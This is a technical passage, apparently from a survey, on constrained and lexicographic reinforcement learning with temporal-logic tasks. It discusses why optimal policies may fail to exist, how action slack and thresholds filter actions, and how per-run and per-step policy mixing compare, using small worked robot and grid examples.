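| 0.001 | 99.9 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 0 | 100 | no visits | 0 |

A return tolerance of 1 therefore requires η to be positive and at most about 0.0102. For small tolerances, halving ν roughly halves the largest permitted η and doubles the time between visits.

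As η falls to zero, the return rises smoothly to 100, but the satisfaction probability stays at 1 until η reaches zero, where it drops to 0. With η = 0.001, the chance that the robot is still in the office after 10,000 steps is about 0.00005, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With η = 0, the robot never leaves. The return would be highest at η = 0, the only value that the formula excludes.

### Near-optimal policies that postpone the task

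The definition of ν-optimality considers only policies with finite memory, but allowing infinite memory would not help here. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. At every step, the agent chooses a letter and receives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and it must choose b infinitely often. They observe that no policy, with finite or infinite memory, attains the supremum of 1/(1 − γ).

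They suggest two ways to come close. The agent can choose a until it has collected almost the whole supremum, and then choose b forever. With γ = 0.99 and a return tolerance of 1, this takes 459 steps, and the agent earns nothing afterwards. Or, at each step, the agent can switch with a small probability to a policy that pursues the task. If the agent earns nothing after the switch, the same tolerance allows a probability of at most about 0.0001. That is a hundredth of the largest permitted η in the robot example, because the switch gives up all later rewards rather than one.

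The agent that stops earning after 459 steps and the robot that visits the coffee room every 99 steps on average both lose no more than 1 unit of return. Both are therefore within the tolerance, although a designer would probably distinguish between them. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) calls policies that postpone the task "seldom practically satisfactory".

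That paper's example is a robot that alternates between a clean and a dirty laboratory and pays a fee for decontamination. The robot earns a reward larger than the fee for each trip from the clean laboratory to the dirty one. Without this reward, the robot would have no optimal policy, only near-optimal ones that postpone the task to avoid the fees.

The two-state variant shows when such a reward is large enough. If the coffee room pays c per visit, the return from the office becomes

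V = (1 + γηc) / ((1 − γ)(1 + γη)).

If c is greater than 1, the return is highest at η = 1, so the best policy is to leave the office at every opportunity. If c equals 1, every η gives a return of 100, and every positive η is optimal. If c is less than 1, even 0.999, the return rises as η falls, and there is no best policy. The size of the sacrifice affects how much return a given policy loses, not whether a best policy exists.

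In the proof for their definition, Bozkurt and colleagues remove from the product MDP every action that lowers the highest achievable satisfaction probability. The supremum v is the best return in the remaining MDP. It follows more generally that a best policy for the ranked objectives exists exactly when some policy both achieves v and satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. In the two-state example, only staying forever achieves v.

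### Average reward and infinite memory

The answer changes if the designer measures performance by the long-run average reward per step. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earns 1 per step while it stays in one state but must visit another state infinitely often. The agent can meet this requirement and still average exactly 1, the highest possible, by making its stays in the first state longer and longer.

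For example, the agent can stay for one rewarded step before the first visit, two before the second, three before the third, and so on. Each visit takes two unrewarded steps, one out and one back. After 100 visits, the agent has had 5,050 rewarded steps and 200 unrewarded ones, for an average reward of about 0.962 per step. After 1,000 visits, the average is about 0.996, and it tends to 1 as the visits continue forever.

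This policy needs infinite memory because the agent must track a number that grows forever. A policy with finite memory eventually settles into a pattern in which visits take up some fixed fraction f of the steps, so its average reward is at most 1 − f. If every stay lasts k rewarded steps, the average is k/(k + 2). Keeping the loss to at most 0.1 requires k ≥ 18, and keeping it to at most 0.01 requires k ≥ 198. The average reward of finite-memory policies again has a supremum that none of them attains.

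Kazemi and colleagues first learn a near-optimal policy with finite memory and then convert it into an optimal one with infinite memory. During learning, the agent normally receives the ordinary reward. At each step, it has a small probability of entering a second mode, where it is penalized at every step until it makes a transition that the automaton accepts. The agent therefore spends most of its time collecting reward but regularly has to make progress on the task.

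Researchers in formal verification studied this problem before it came up in reinforcement learning. They usually call the long-run average the mean payoff, and they express the logical requirement as a parity condition, which generalises the Büchi condition. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) examines games against an opponent. In one of its proofs, the player repeats a profitable cycle for longer and longer periods between the required visits, so the visits have no effect on the long-run average.

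*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) analyses the same combination in MDPs. It constructs an optimal policy from two memoryless policies and a counter that determines when to switch between them. In general the counter has no upper bound, but a bounded counter is enough for any positive tolerance. In Kazemi and colleagues' example, a counter that goes up to 18 would be enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

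Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that either some memoryless policy is optimal or every optimal policy needs infinite memory. A polynomial-time algorithm can determine which case applies. These results concern an MDP that includes the states of the automaton, so a policy that is memoryless in this MDP may still need memory in the original environment.

The same difficulty appears when the designer sets a lower limit on the average instead of maximising it. According to *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011), a policy may need infinite memory to achieve an average of at least a given number, but finite memory is enough if the average must be strictly greater than that number. In the example, an average of at least 1 requires ever longer stays, while stays of 19 steps are enough for an average greater than 0.9.

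Results for MDPs do not always carry over to games. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) presents an objective for which both the maximising and the minimising player have optimal memoryless randomised policies in every MDP. In a game between the two, the maximising player can need infinite memory, even without chance events.

### Why infinite memory does not help under discounting

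A single step without reward does not change a long-run average, and neither do infinitely many such steps if they become rare enough. A discounted sum, however, gives every step a fixed positive weight, so a step without reward at time t lowers the sum by γᵗ. The agent cannot make up this loss later, because no later step gives a reward greater than 1.

Under any satisfying policy, the robot must eventually reach the coffee room, so there is some time T by which it has done so with positive probability q. The policy then loses at least qγᵀ. Postponing the visit makes this bound smaller but never zero, however much memory the policy has.

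The policy with ever longer stays does rather badly under discounting. In the two-state variant with γ = 0.99, a robot that stays in the office for one step, then two, then three, and so on has a return of about 89.3. A robot that leaves at random with probability η = 0.05 needs no memory and has a return of 95.3, although its long-run average is lower, at about 0.952 compared with 1. The robot with ever longer stays loses about 10.7 units of return, about 8.7 of them because of the twelve visits it makes in the first hundred steps.

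### Why safety constraints do not cause the problem

If the specification contains only a safety formula and the MDP is finite, a best policy always exists. Bozkurt and colleagues note that a policy maximises the probability of safety if and only if it never takes an action that lowers the highest achievable probability. The designer can delete all such actions, which leaves an ordinary finite MDP that has a deterministic, memoryless policy with the highest return.

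Suppose the robot can avoid the stairwell forever with probability 0.9 at best. If it takes only the remaining actions, the highest achievable probability changes as chance events occur, but its average stays at 0.9. That probability is zero once the robot has fallen and never exceeds 1, so the chance that the robot has not fallen after n steps must be at least 0.9. Since this is true for every n, the robot avoids the stairwell forever with probability at least 0.9.

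The same argument fails for visits to the coffee room. Staying in the office for another step never lowers the highest achievable satisfaction probability, because the robot can still leave afterwards, but a robot that always stays violates the formula. For the Büchi condition, Bozkurt and colleagues therefore describe choosing among the remaining actions as "necessary but not sufficient". They give each of these actions a positive probability, so that the robot cannot postpone the task forever.

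Chatterjee and Doyen study a case in which the resource requirement is a safety property. An agent must visit a target again and again while its energy never drops below zero. In their example, it first collects 20 units of energy and then makes an attempt that costs 20 and succeeds with probability one half. After a failure, it recharges 10 units and tries again. The agent needs only finite memory for such tasks, at most twice the number of states times the largest amount of energy gained or lost in one step. It is not rewarded for surplus energy, so it has no reason to visit the target less and less often.

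The restriction to finite MDPs matters because if there were infinitely many routes and the nth avoided the stairwell with probability 1 − 1/n, there would be no safest route. It also matters when there is no reward to maximise. In that case, deterministic, memoryless policies suffice for any parity condition in a finite MDP. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) shows that with infinitely many states, some parity conditions need infinite memory, and every finite-memory policy satisfies them with probability zero.

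In a finite MDP, a designer can ensure that a best policy exists by replacing "again and again" with a deadline. Suppose the robot in the two-state variant must visit the coffee room at least once in every 100 consecutive steps. This is a safety property, and the best policy is to leave the office as late as the deadline allows, which gives a return of about 99.4. The designer then has to decide how often the robot should visit the coffee room, which "again and again" leaves open.

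## How does a learner decide which actions are close enough to the best?

A learner needs exact values to delete every action that lowers the highest achievable probability of safety, but it only has estimates. Two equally safe actions might have estimated values of 0.8997 and 0.9002, and a learner that kept only the higher one would discard the other because of noise in the data. It would then have only one action left, so the lower-ranked objectives could not affect its choice.

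Learners therefore keep every action whose estimated value is close to the best. The permitted distance is the action slack τ. In state s, an action a survives if

max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) ≤ τ,

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The slack should be larger than the errors in the estimates but smaller than the true difference between good actions and bad ones. The learner knows neither quantity in advance.

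### Two filters and a random choice

Bozkurt and colleagues apply slack twice, once for safety and once for the task. Their algorithm works on the product MDP and never estimates the transition probabilities. It keeps three tables of action values instead: one for safety, one for the task and one for return. At each step, it chooses an action as follows:

1. With a small probability, it tries any available action. This exploration fades during training.
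2. Otherwise, it finds the highest safety value in the current state and keeps the actions within the safety slack of it.
3. Among these, it finds the highest task value and keeps the actions within the task slack of it.
4. With probability η, it picks one of the remaining actions at random.
5. Otherwise, it picks the remaining action with the highest estimated return.

Suppose both slacks are 0.05 and the robot stands at a junction with these estimates:

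| Action | Safety value | Task value | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.98 | 0.60 | 40 |
| East | 0.97 | 0.90 | 50 |
| South | 0.95 | 0.88 | 70 |
| West | 0.80 | 1.00 | 95 |

West fails the safety filter because its safety value is 0.18 below the best. The highest task value among the other three actions is 0.90, so north fails the task filter. The robot then usually goes south, which has the higher return of the two remaining actions, and occasionally goes east. West has the best task value and the best return, but the safety filter has already removed it.

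After each step, the algorithm updates all three tables. It updates the safety and task tables with Q-learning, which moves the estimate for an action towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It updates the return table with SARSA, a similar rule that uses the value of the action the policy actually chooses next. The return estimates therefore reflect any return lost through the random choices in step 4. The final policy keeps those choices because they stop the robot from postponing the task forever.

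### Rewards that stand in for probabilities

Q-learning estimates discounted sums of rewards, but the two filters need probabilities. The algorithm therefore uses artificial rewards whose expected sum approaches a probability.

For safety, the agent receives a small reward r in every safe state and nothing in an unsafe one, with a discount factor of 1 − r. If a run stays safe forever, its discounted rewards sum to r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1. If it becomes unsafe after n steps, they sum to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.0001, the sum is about 0.01 for a violation after 100 steps, but 0.63 for a violation after 10,000 steps. As r approaches zero, so does the sum for any violating run, and the expected sum approaches the probability of staying safe.

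For the task, the reward is again r in accepting states and zero elsewhere. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² in the others, so the long stretches between visits have little effect on the sum when r is small. (A variant called eventual discounting removes the discount outside accepting states altogether.) If a run visits an accepting state every k steps, its sum counted from a visit is

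r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − r²)ᵏ⁻¹),

or roughly 1/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.01, a run that visits every 2 steps is worth 0.99 and one that visits every 100 steps is worth only 0.51, although both satisfy the formula. With r = 0.0001, the slower run is also worth 0.99. If r is too large, a fast policy that succeeds with probability 0.64 can therefore look better than a slow one that always succeeds.

### What the proofs establish

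Bozkurt and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that if r and the slack are small enough, the safety filter in every state keeps exactly the actions that maximise the probability of safety. Lemma 3 gives the same result for the task filter in the MDP that remains after the less safe actions are removed. Theorem 1 combines the two lemmas to show that, for any ν, the algorithm converges to a ν-optimal policy if both artificial rewards, both slacks and η are small enough, and if the step size and exploration decrease properly during training.

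A short calculation shows when a slack works. Let g be the smallest amount by which a wrong action falls short of the best one in any state, and let e be the largest error in any estimated value, whether it comes from limited data or from the artificial rewards. The estimated difference between two actions is then wrong by at most 2e. The filter is certain to make the right choice everywhere if

2e ≤ τ < g − 2e.

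With g = 0.1 and e = 0.01, any slack from 0.02 up to just below 0.08 works. A suitable slack exists whenever e is less than a quarter of g. In a finite MDP, g is always positive, and e shrinks with more data and a smaller r.

The theorem does not show how to choose the parameters. The gap g depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a user who picks a slack of 0.05 cannot check whether it is small enough. There is also no formula for computing η from a desired ν. Unlike the guarantees for CMDPs, the theorem has no confidence parameter δ and no bound on the number of steps, because it describes only the limit of endless training. Very small parameters are safer, but a smaller slack requires more accurate estimates and a smaller r makes the values slower to learn.

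### The grid experiment

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5-by-6 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into an obstacle or the edge of the grid stays where it is. Some cells are traps that the agent can never leave.

The safety formula forbids the agent to spend two consecutive steps in one restricted cell, so it may pass through if it leaves at once. The task is to reach the right-hand side of the grid, eventually stay there, and visit a target cell on that side again and again. The only reward is 1 per step in a corner of the right-hand side. There are two ways across:

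| Route | Probability of safety | Probability of the task | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the restricted cell | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Between the traps | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The restricted cell lies between the edge of the grid and an obstacle, so a sideways slip, which has a total probability of 0.2, leaves the agent in the cell for a second step. This breaks the safety rule, but the agent can still complete the task. On the other route, the agent must cross two cells with traps beside them. It avoids a slip in each with probability 0.8, so the probability of crossing both without slipping is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

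A single combined formula therefore ranks the restricted cell above the route between the traps, while the lexicographic order ranks that route higher, even though the learner has a 36 per cent chance of getting stuck on it.

Training took 131,072 episodes of 1,024 steps, or about 134 million steps, for a product MDP with at most 270 states. The reward r was 0.0001 for safety and 0.01 for the task. The two slacks, the step size, and η all started at 0.5 and gradually fell to 0.05. The agent learned the route between the traps. It kept only the left move in the cell to the left of the restricted cell, and only the right move in the cell to the right, so that no slip could push it into the restricted cell.

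Once the agent reaches the rewarded corner, the highest possible expected return is about 88. The learned policy had a return of about 85, so it was within a return tolerance of 3. The policy selects actions to keep the agent in the corner, so the agent reaches the target cell only occasionally, when random actions, taken with probability 0.05, move it there.

### One slack that is both too large and too small

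The experiment produced the intended policy, but its final slack of 0.05 does not satisfy the condition in Lemma 2. In the cell to the left of the restricted one, an agent that pushes against the edge of the grid usually stays in place, but with probability 0.1 it slips into the restricted cell. Once there, it fails to leave in time with probability 0.2. The push therefore lowers the highest achievable probability of safety by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. This is less than the slack of 0.05, so a learner with accurate values would keep the action.

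Bozkurt and colleagues report that the agent discarded the action. Either the agent overestimated the gap by at least 0.03, or the program differed from the published description. Either way, the correct result does not show that a slack of 0.05 was small enough.

The same slack of 0.05 is too small for the estimates in the restricted cell. Leaving to the left and leaving to the right are each safe with probability 0.8. With a step size of 0.05, each new outcome counts for 5 per cent of the estimate, which makes the estimate about as noisy as an average over 40 outcomes. Both estimates fluctuate around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The slack would therefore exclude one of the two exits more than half the time, although both belong in the permitted set.

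A smaller step size would make the estimates more accurate. With a step size of 0.0001, the standard deviation of the difference between two estimates would be about 0.004, so a slack of 0.01 would separate real gaps of 0.02 from noise fairly reliably. But each estimate would then average over some 20,000 outcomes, so learning would take much longer.

Starting with a large slack and reducing it, as in the experiment, keeps good actions available while the estimates are still poor. But Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if the slack shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the estimated values of two equally good actions may always differ by more than the slack. The values of the lower-priority objectives will then be wrong. They expect a very slow reduction to work in practice but do not prove it. They suggest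 that tying the reduction to how fast the estimates are changing could lead to a formal guarantee, but leave this open.

Their own convergence theorem has the same limitation as Bozkurt and colleagues' theorem. It requires the slack to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state, and they acknowledge that a user generally cannot know this difference beforehand. Taken literally, the condition could never hold when two actions in a state have exactly the same value, which is when the second objective matters. The sensible reading is that the slack must be below the smallest nonzero difference.

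### How small concessions add up

If the slack is larger than the smallest gap, the agent may give up a little value at every step. Let γ be the discount factor of the objective in question. An agent that takes an action τ short of the best at the first step, and acts optimally afterwards, loses τ. A second concession one step later costs another γτ, a third γ²τ, and so on. The total loss is at most

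τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ).

Skalse and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show that this bound is tight. One action gives a reward of τ at every step, and the other gives no reward. The second action is always exactly τ worse than the first, so it passes the filter, and an agent that keeps choosing it loses the full τ/(1 − γ).

In the grid experiment, the slack for safety was 0.05 and the discount factor was 0.9999, so the bound is 0.05/0.0001 = 500. Safety values lie between 0 and 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the slack would have to be 0.000001, far below any realistic estimation error.

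The bound describes the worst case, but losses can also accumulate substantially in the grid. An agent with accurate values and a slack of 0.05 could stand beside the restricted cell and push against the edge until it slipped in, then leave on the right. It would be certain to reach the right-hand side, so the task filter would favour this over the route between the traps. Each push lowers the probability of safety by 0.02, but the agent needs ten pushes on average, so the total loss is 0.2. Its probability of safety would therefore be 0.8, the same as on the route that the lexicographic order is supposed to rule out.

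Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the limit, an agent with any positive slack τ loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the two highest objectives. No such bound holds from the third objective onwards. With too much slack on the first objective, the agent keeps actions that a strict order would exclude. If one of these has a very high value for the second objective, the agent rejects the actions that the strict order would have chosen, and the value of the remaining action for the third objective can be anything. Bozkurt and colleagues rank return third, so the bound does not cover it.

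### Working backwards from a total loss

The same formula can turn a total allowance into a slack for each action. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) consider a driver who wants to save time and effort in a car that can drive itself on some roads. A tired driver ranks self-driving roads first, with no slack, while a rested driver ranks travel time first but may accept a slightly slower trip to get more self-driving.

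The user states the largest acceptable loss D for each objective, and the algorithm sets the slack per action to (1 − γ)D so that the losses add up to at most D. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and D = 5, each action may fall at most 0.05 short of the best. The slack is measured from the best value that the higher objectives still permit. Wray and colleagues, unlike Bozkurt and colleagues, assume that the transition probabilities are known, so they do not have to deal with estimation error.

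The guarantee is conservative because it must hold even if the learner makes a concession at every step. A single detour that gives up 2 units would use less than half of the allowance of 5, but the filter rejects it because each action may give up only 0.05. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that slacks chosen this way are generally too tight to express what users want. They cite Pineda and colleagues (2015), who found that an algorithm that ignores the bound can still be useful, though it loses the guarantee. Wray and colleagues themselves note that users can relax the bound in practice.

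Slack can also protect objectives that the designer initially left out. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein study agents whose models omit parts of the real world, which leads the agents to cause side effects while pursuing their main objective. The agent uses feedback to learn a penalty for these side effects, and the slack lets it give up some performance on its main objective to reduce them. This approach limited the side effects in three test domains.

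### Thresholds in place of slack

Some methods accept an action if its value reaches a fixed threshold, however good the best action is. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, such as a traveller's need to arrive within 30 minutes, with a slack, such as accepting a trip up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest. They trace the threshold approach to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), whose algorithm treats all values above the threshold as equal.

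The two rules differ most when the agent is already in danger. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, the slack is 0.05, and the best two actions have safety values of 0.99 and 0.96. Both rules keep both actions. If the robot has skidded towards the stairs and the best two values are now 0.60 and 0.57, the slack rule still keeps both. Under the threshold rule that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes, a learner that finds no action above the threshold keeps only the best one, so the robot must take the safest action. But setting a threshold requires some idea of what level is achievable, and the paper calls the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

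Tercan and Prabhu show that thresholds for individual actions can fail even in a small maze. The main objective is to reach a goal, which gives a reward on arrival, and the second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. If the threshold equals the reward and the agent discounts future rewards, only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent takes the fastest route, straight over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the threshold never requires the agent to go there.

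They add that slack leads to similar contradictions. Suppose the goal pays 1, γ is 0.99, the direct path takes two steps across a bad tile, and a clean detour takes four. The direct path is worth 0.99 and the detour about 0.970, so the slack must be at least about 0.02 to permit the detour. Waiting one step and then taking the direct path is worth about 0.980, so this slack also permits waiting. After waiting, the agent is in the same state, so it can wait again. Standing still avoids the bad tiles just as the detour does, so the second objective gives the agent no reason to move.

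The right slack also depends on the scale of the values, since 0.05 is large for a probability but tiny for a return that can reach 100. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the slack proportional to the best value in the state, such as 5 per cent of it. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), methods that filter actions also have to compare every candidate, which restricts them to problems with separate, countable actions. A robot arm that can apply any torque within a range has continuous actions instead.

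### Slack on the whole policy

The tolerance can instead apply to the whole policy. The learner first finds the best value of the highest-priority objective from the starting state, then maximises the second objective over all policies whose value on the first objective is within the tolerance of that best. With a tolerance of 5, the car may take the detour that loses 2, provided its other concessions lose no more than 3 in total. This also rules out waiting forever in the maze, because the tolerance limits the total loss.

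In effect, the second stage is a CMDP whose limit is the best value minus the tolerance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that, under a strict ranking of reward sums, some memoryless policy is best from every starting state, and contrasts this with CMDPs. (The robot that must visit the coffee room again and again is not a counterexample, because the probability of satisfying that formula is not a sum of rewards.) In a CMDP, the best action in a state can depend on how much of the allowance the policy uses elsewhere, so a learner cannot judge each state's actions separately.

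Tercan and Prabhu note that a series of constrained Markov decision processes can replace the ranking if the designer has a threshold for each objective. The learner starts with the most important constraint and keeps adding the next one as long as some policy can meet them all.

In a second group of algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, Skalse and colleagues apply a tolerance τ to the policy as a whole. These algorithms maximise each objective while Lagrange multipliers keep the higher-priority objectives within τ of the levels already reached. τ must be positive for the multipliers to work, because the Slater gap would be zero at τ = 0. During training, τ shrinks towards zero, so the aim is still a strict ranking of the objectives.

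Their experiments include both kinds of slack, with ten runs per environment. In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay in a safe region, the method with slack per action earned the most reward of the algorithms that learned fairly safe policies. The two methods with a whole-policy tolerance avoided costs more aggressively and earned less. In a grid with unsafe squares, the method with slack per action was the safest but earned no reward, while the two whole-policy methods earned the most and were about as safe as most of the competing algorithms. The methods differ in much more than their slack, so these results do not show which kind of slack is better.

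Tercan and Prabhu also adjust the whole policy. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each update to avoid reducing the objectives ranked above that one. On a maze of the kind where filtering actions fails, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90 of 100 test episodes. When avoiding bad tiles was ranked first and speed second, 7 of 10 runs did. *LPPG-RL* argues that this approach still needs thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. It proposes a projection method that avoids this tuning.

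For temporal-logic tasks with an average reward, Kazemi and colleagues use no action filter. They combine the ordinary reward with penalties that force regular progress on the task, and prove that for any tolerance, suitable parameters keep the policy's loss in average reward within it. A small enough probability of interrupting the agent to demand progress must be chosen first, then a large enough penalty for resetting the automaton. The proof contains formulas for both, but the learner does not know two of the quantities they depend on, the best achievable average reward and how long the agent takes to resume after an interruption. The method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes the highest satisfaction probability for the tasks they consider either 0 or 1. The method therefore does not cover a grid with traps, where the safest route succeeds with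 probability 0.64.

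## How does mixing policies trade return against the constraint?

One policy may have a high return but exceed the cost limit, while another stays far below the limit but has a lower return. Choosing between them at random gives results in between. In a once-per-run mixture, the agent draws a policy before the run and follows it to the end. With per-step randomisation, it chooses again at random at every step. Both methods can reach the same expected return and cost, but they can produce very different runs.

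### One draw before each run

Suppose policy A has an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 40, policy B has a return of 6 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 25. If the robot follows A in a share w of its runs and B in the others, then

return = 10w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 4w,

cost = 40w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 35w.

The cost reaches 25 at w = 4/7, where the return is about 8.29. With a constraint tolerance of 2, the cost may reach 27, so w can rise to 22/35 and the return to about 8.51. Each extra unit of allowed cost raises the return by 4/35, or about 0.114. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier λ when A and B are the only policies available.

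Adding a third policy changes how much return each extra unit of allowed cost adds. Suppose policy C has a return of 9 and a cost of 20. The best mixture at a limit of 25 now follows A in a quarter of the runs and C in the rest, for a return of 9.25. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 adds only 0.05 to the return. Below a limit of 20, where the best mixture combines B and C, each extra unit adds 0.2. Because the designer can always mix policies, the gain per unit never rises as the limit loosens, so a given tolerance adds the most return when the limit is tight.

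### The occupancy measure

These calculations assume that the return and cost of a mixture are exact averages. The occupancy measure shows why. For each state s and action a, it gives the discounted share of time that the robot spends in s taking a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the robot is in s and takes a at step t).

The entries add up to 1. Multiplying each entry by its reward, adding the products and dividing by 1 − γ gives the expected return. The same calculation with costs gives the expected cost. In the corridor example, a limit of 25 means the corridor's entries may add up to at most 0.25.

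In a once-per-run mixture, the probability of each run is the weighted average of its probabilities under the individual policies. The same is therefore true of the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, the occupancy measure, and any weighted sum of its entries. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, point out that this holds for any individual policies, including neural networks of any architecture.

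Return is a nonlinear function of the action probabilities. In the two-state example, where the robot leaves the office with probability η, the return is 100/(1 + 0.99η). But as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes, a CMDP becomes a linear program when its unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure. The program maximises a weighted sum of the entries subject to the cost limit and one balance equation per state. Each balance equation ensures that the robot leaves the state as often as it arrives there, after adjusting for where it starts and for discounting. Standard software can solve such a program if the transition probabilities are known.

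### Repairing a policy that exceeds the limit

Mixing can also turn a policy that slightly exceeds the limit into one that meets it. Suppose the learned policy has an expected cost of d + ε and a careful policy has a cost of d − ζ. If the robot follows the careful policy with probability w, the expected cost is

(1 − w)(d + ε) + w(d − ζ) = d + ε − w(ε + ζ).

Setting this equal to d gives w = ε/(ε + ζ). With an excess of 1 and a gap of 5, the robot must follow the careful policy in one run out of six. In the example with A and B, the excess is 15 and the gap is 20, so B gets a weight of 15/35 = 3/7, as before.

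The designer can choose the weight using an upper bound ε on the excess and a lower bound ζ on the gap. If the true excess is smaller than ε or the true gap is larger than ζ, the same weight leaves the mixture below the limit. Overestimating the gap makes the weight too small, so the mixture can exceed the limit.

The repair lowers the return by w times the difference between the two policies' returns. With γ = 0.99, correcting an excess of 1 with a gap of 5 could reduce the return by almost 17. To keep the total loss, including the learner's own return tolerance, to 1 in this worst case, the learner must first reach tolerances of about 0.048, which takes about 430 times as much data as tolerances of 1. Repairing a relaxed policy afterwards therefore saves almost no data compared with aiming for strict feasibility from the start.

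### A new choice at every step

In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, mixing two policies equally returns more when the robot chooses once per run than when it chooses at every step. Always staying in the office returns 100, and always leaving at the first opportunity returns about 50.3. If the robot picks one of these policies with equal probability at the start of each run, its expected return is their average, about 75.1. Choosing between staying and leaving with equal probability at every step returns about 66.9.

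The difference arises because the leaving policy spends half its time in the coffee room, where there is nothing to decide. In the once-per-run mixture, the runs that always leave account for only about a third of the discounted time in the office. To match the mixture with a memoryless policy, the robot has to leave with probability

d(office, leave) / (d(office, leave) + d(office, stay)),

which is about 0.334. Substituting this for η gives the same return of 75.1. The same ratio works in every state of a finite discounted MDP, so for any once-per-run mixture there is one memoryless policy with the same expected return and cost. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) uses such an average of occupancy measures to construct an optimal memoryless policy from N + 1 simpler ones when there are N constraints.

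Policies with the same expected cost can differ widely in how much the cost varies between runs. Suppose the robot can choose at each step whether to be in the corridor. If it stays there throughout a quarter of its runs and avoids it in the others, the expected cost is 25, but each run costs either 100 or nothing. If it enters independently with probability 0.25 at each step, the expected cost is also 25, but the standard deviation between runs is only about 3.

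Temporal-logic requirements are more sensitive to this choice, because the occupancy measure does not determine whether a run satisfies a formula. The equal-weight mixture that picks a policy once per run visits the coffee room again and again, as the formula requires, in only half its runs. The memoryless policy that leaves with probability 0.334 has the same occupancy measure but satisfies the formula with probability 1.

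With a return tolerance of 1, a once-per-run mixture can put a weight of at most about 0.02 on the leaving policy, so at least about 98 per cent of its runs never visit the coffee room. Per-step randomisation with η = 0.0102 loses the same amount of return but completes the task with probability 1. A once-per-run mixture can be ν-optimal only if every policy in it satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability.

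A small probability of a reckless action at every step is more dangerous than the same probability of drawing a reckless policy once, before the run. Suppose a reckless action sends the robot down the stairs. If the robot takes this action with probability 0.001 at every step, it falls within 1,000 steps in about 63 per cent of its runs, and it eventually falls with probability 1. If it instead draws a reckless policy before the run with probability 0.001, it falls in at most one run in a thousand. Per-step randomisation therefore suits a recurring task only if none of the random actions can ruin the run. Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm meets this condition, at least when its values are accurate, because it removes unsafe actions before it randomises.

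Once-per-run mixing has a legitimate use when the constraint sets a numerical minimum on the satisfaction probability. If the task only has to succeed with probability 0.95, the robot can follow a satisfying policy in 95 per cent of its runs and stay in the office in the others. This meets the minimum exactly, though the designer may not want a robot that ignores its task in one run out of twenty.

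### How many random choices are necessary

The linear program also shows how much randomness an optimal policy needs in a CMDP. A building with 50 squares and four actions has 200 entries in its occupancy measure. With K limits, the program has 50 balance equations and K inequalities, and some optimal solution has at most 50 + K positive entries. Each square the robot visits has at least one positive entry, so at most K are left for additional actions. With one limit, the robot needs to randomize between two actions in at most one square.

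Researchers have proved versions of this bound for several settings. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, a problem with K limits on long-run average costs never requires random choices in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy settles into a single set of recurring states. For mixtures that pick one policy per run, *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum for problems that eventually end. Under that result, W + 1 deterministic policies are enough for W constraints, and each can differ from the next in exactly one state.

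A limit counts towards the bound on the number of policies only if it restricts the optimum. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that r + 1 deterministic policies are enough for long-run averages, where r is the number of independent constraints that bind. If the robot has limits on energy, noise and corridor time but only the energy limit binds, two policies suffice. Two binding limits on the same quantity, such as energy in kilowatt-hours and energy in euros, count as one.

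A memoryless policy that randomises in only one square may still need infinitely many random choices, because the robot can return to that square forever and must choose at random each time. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* constructs optimal policies that avoid this by letting the chosen actions change over time. The number of constraints limits how much these policies randomise along any run.

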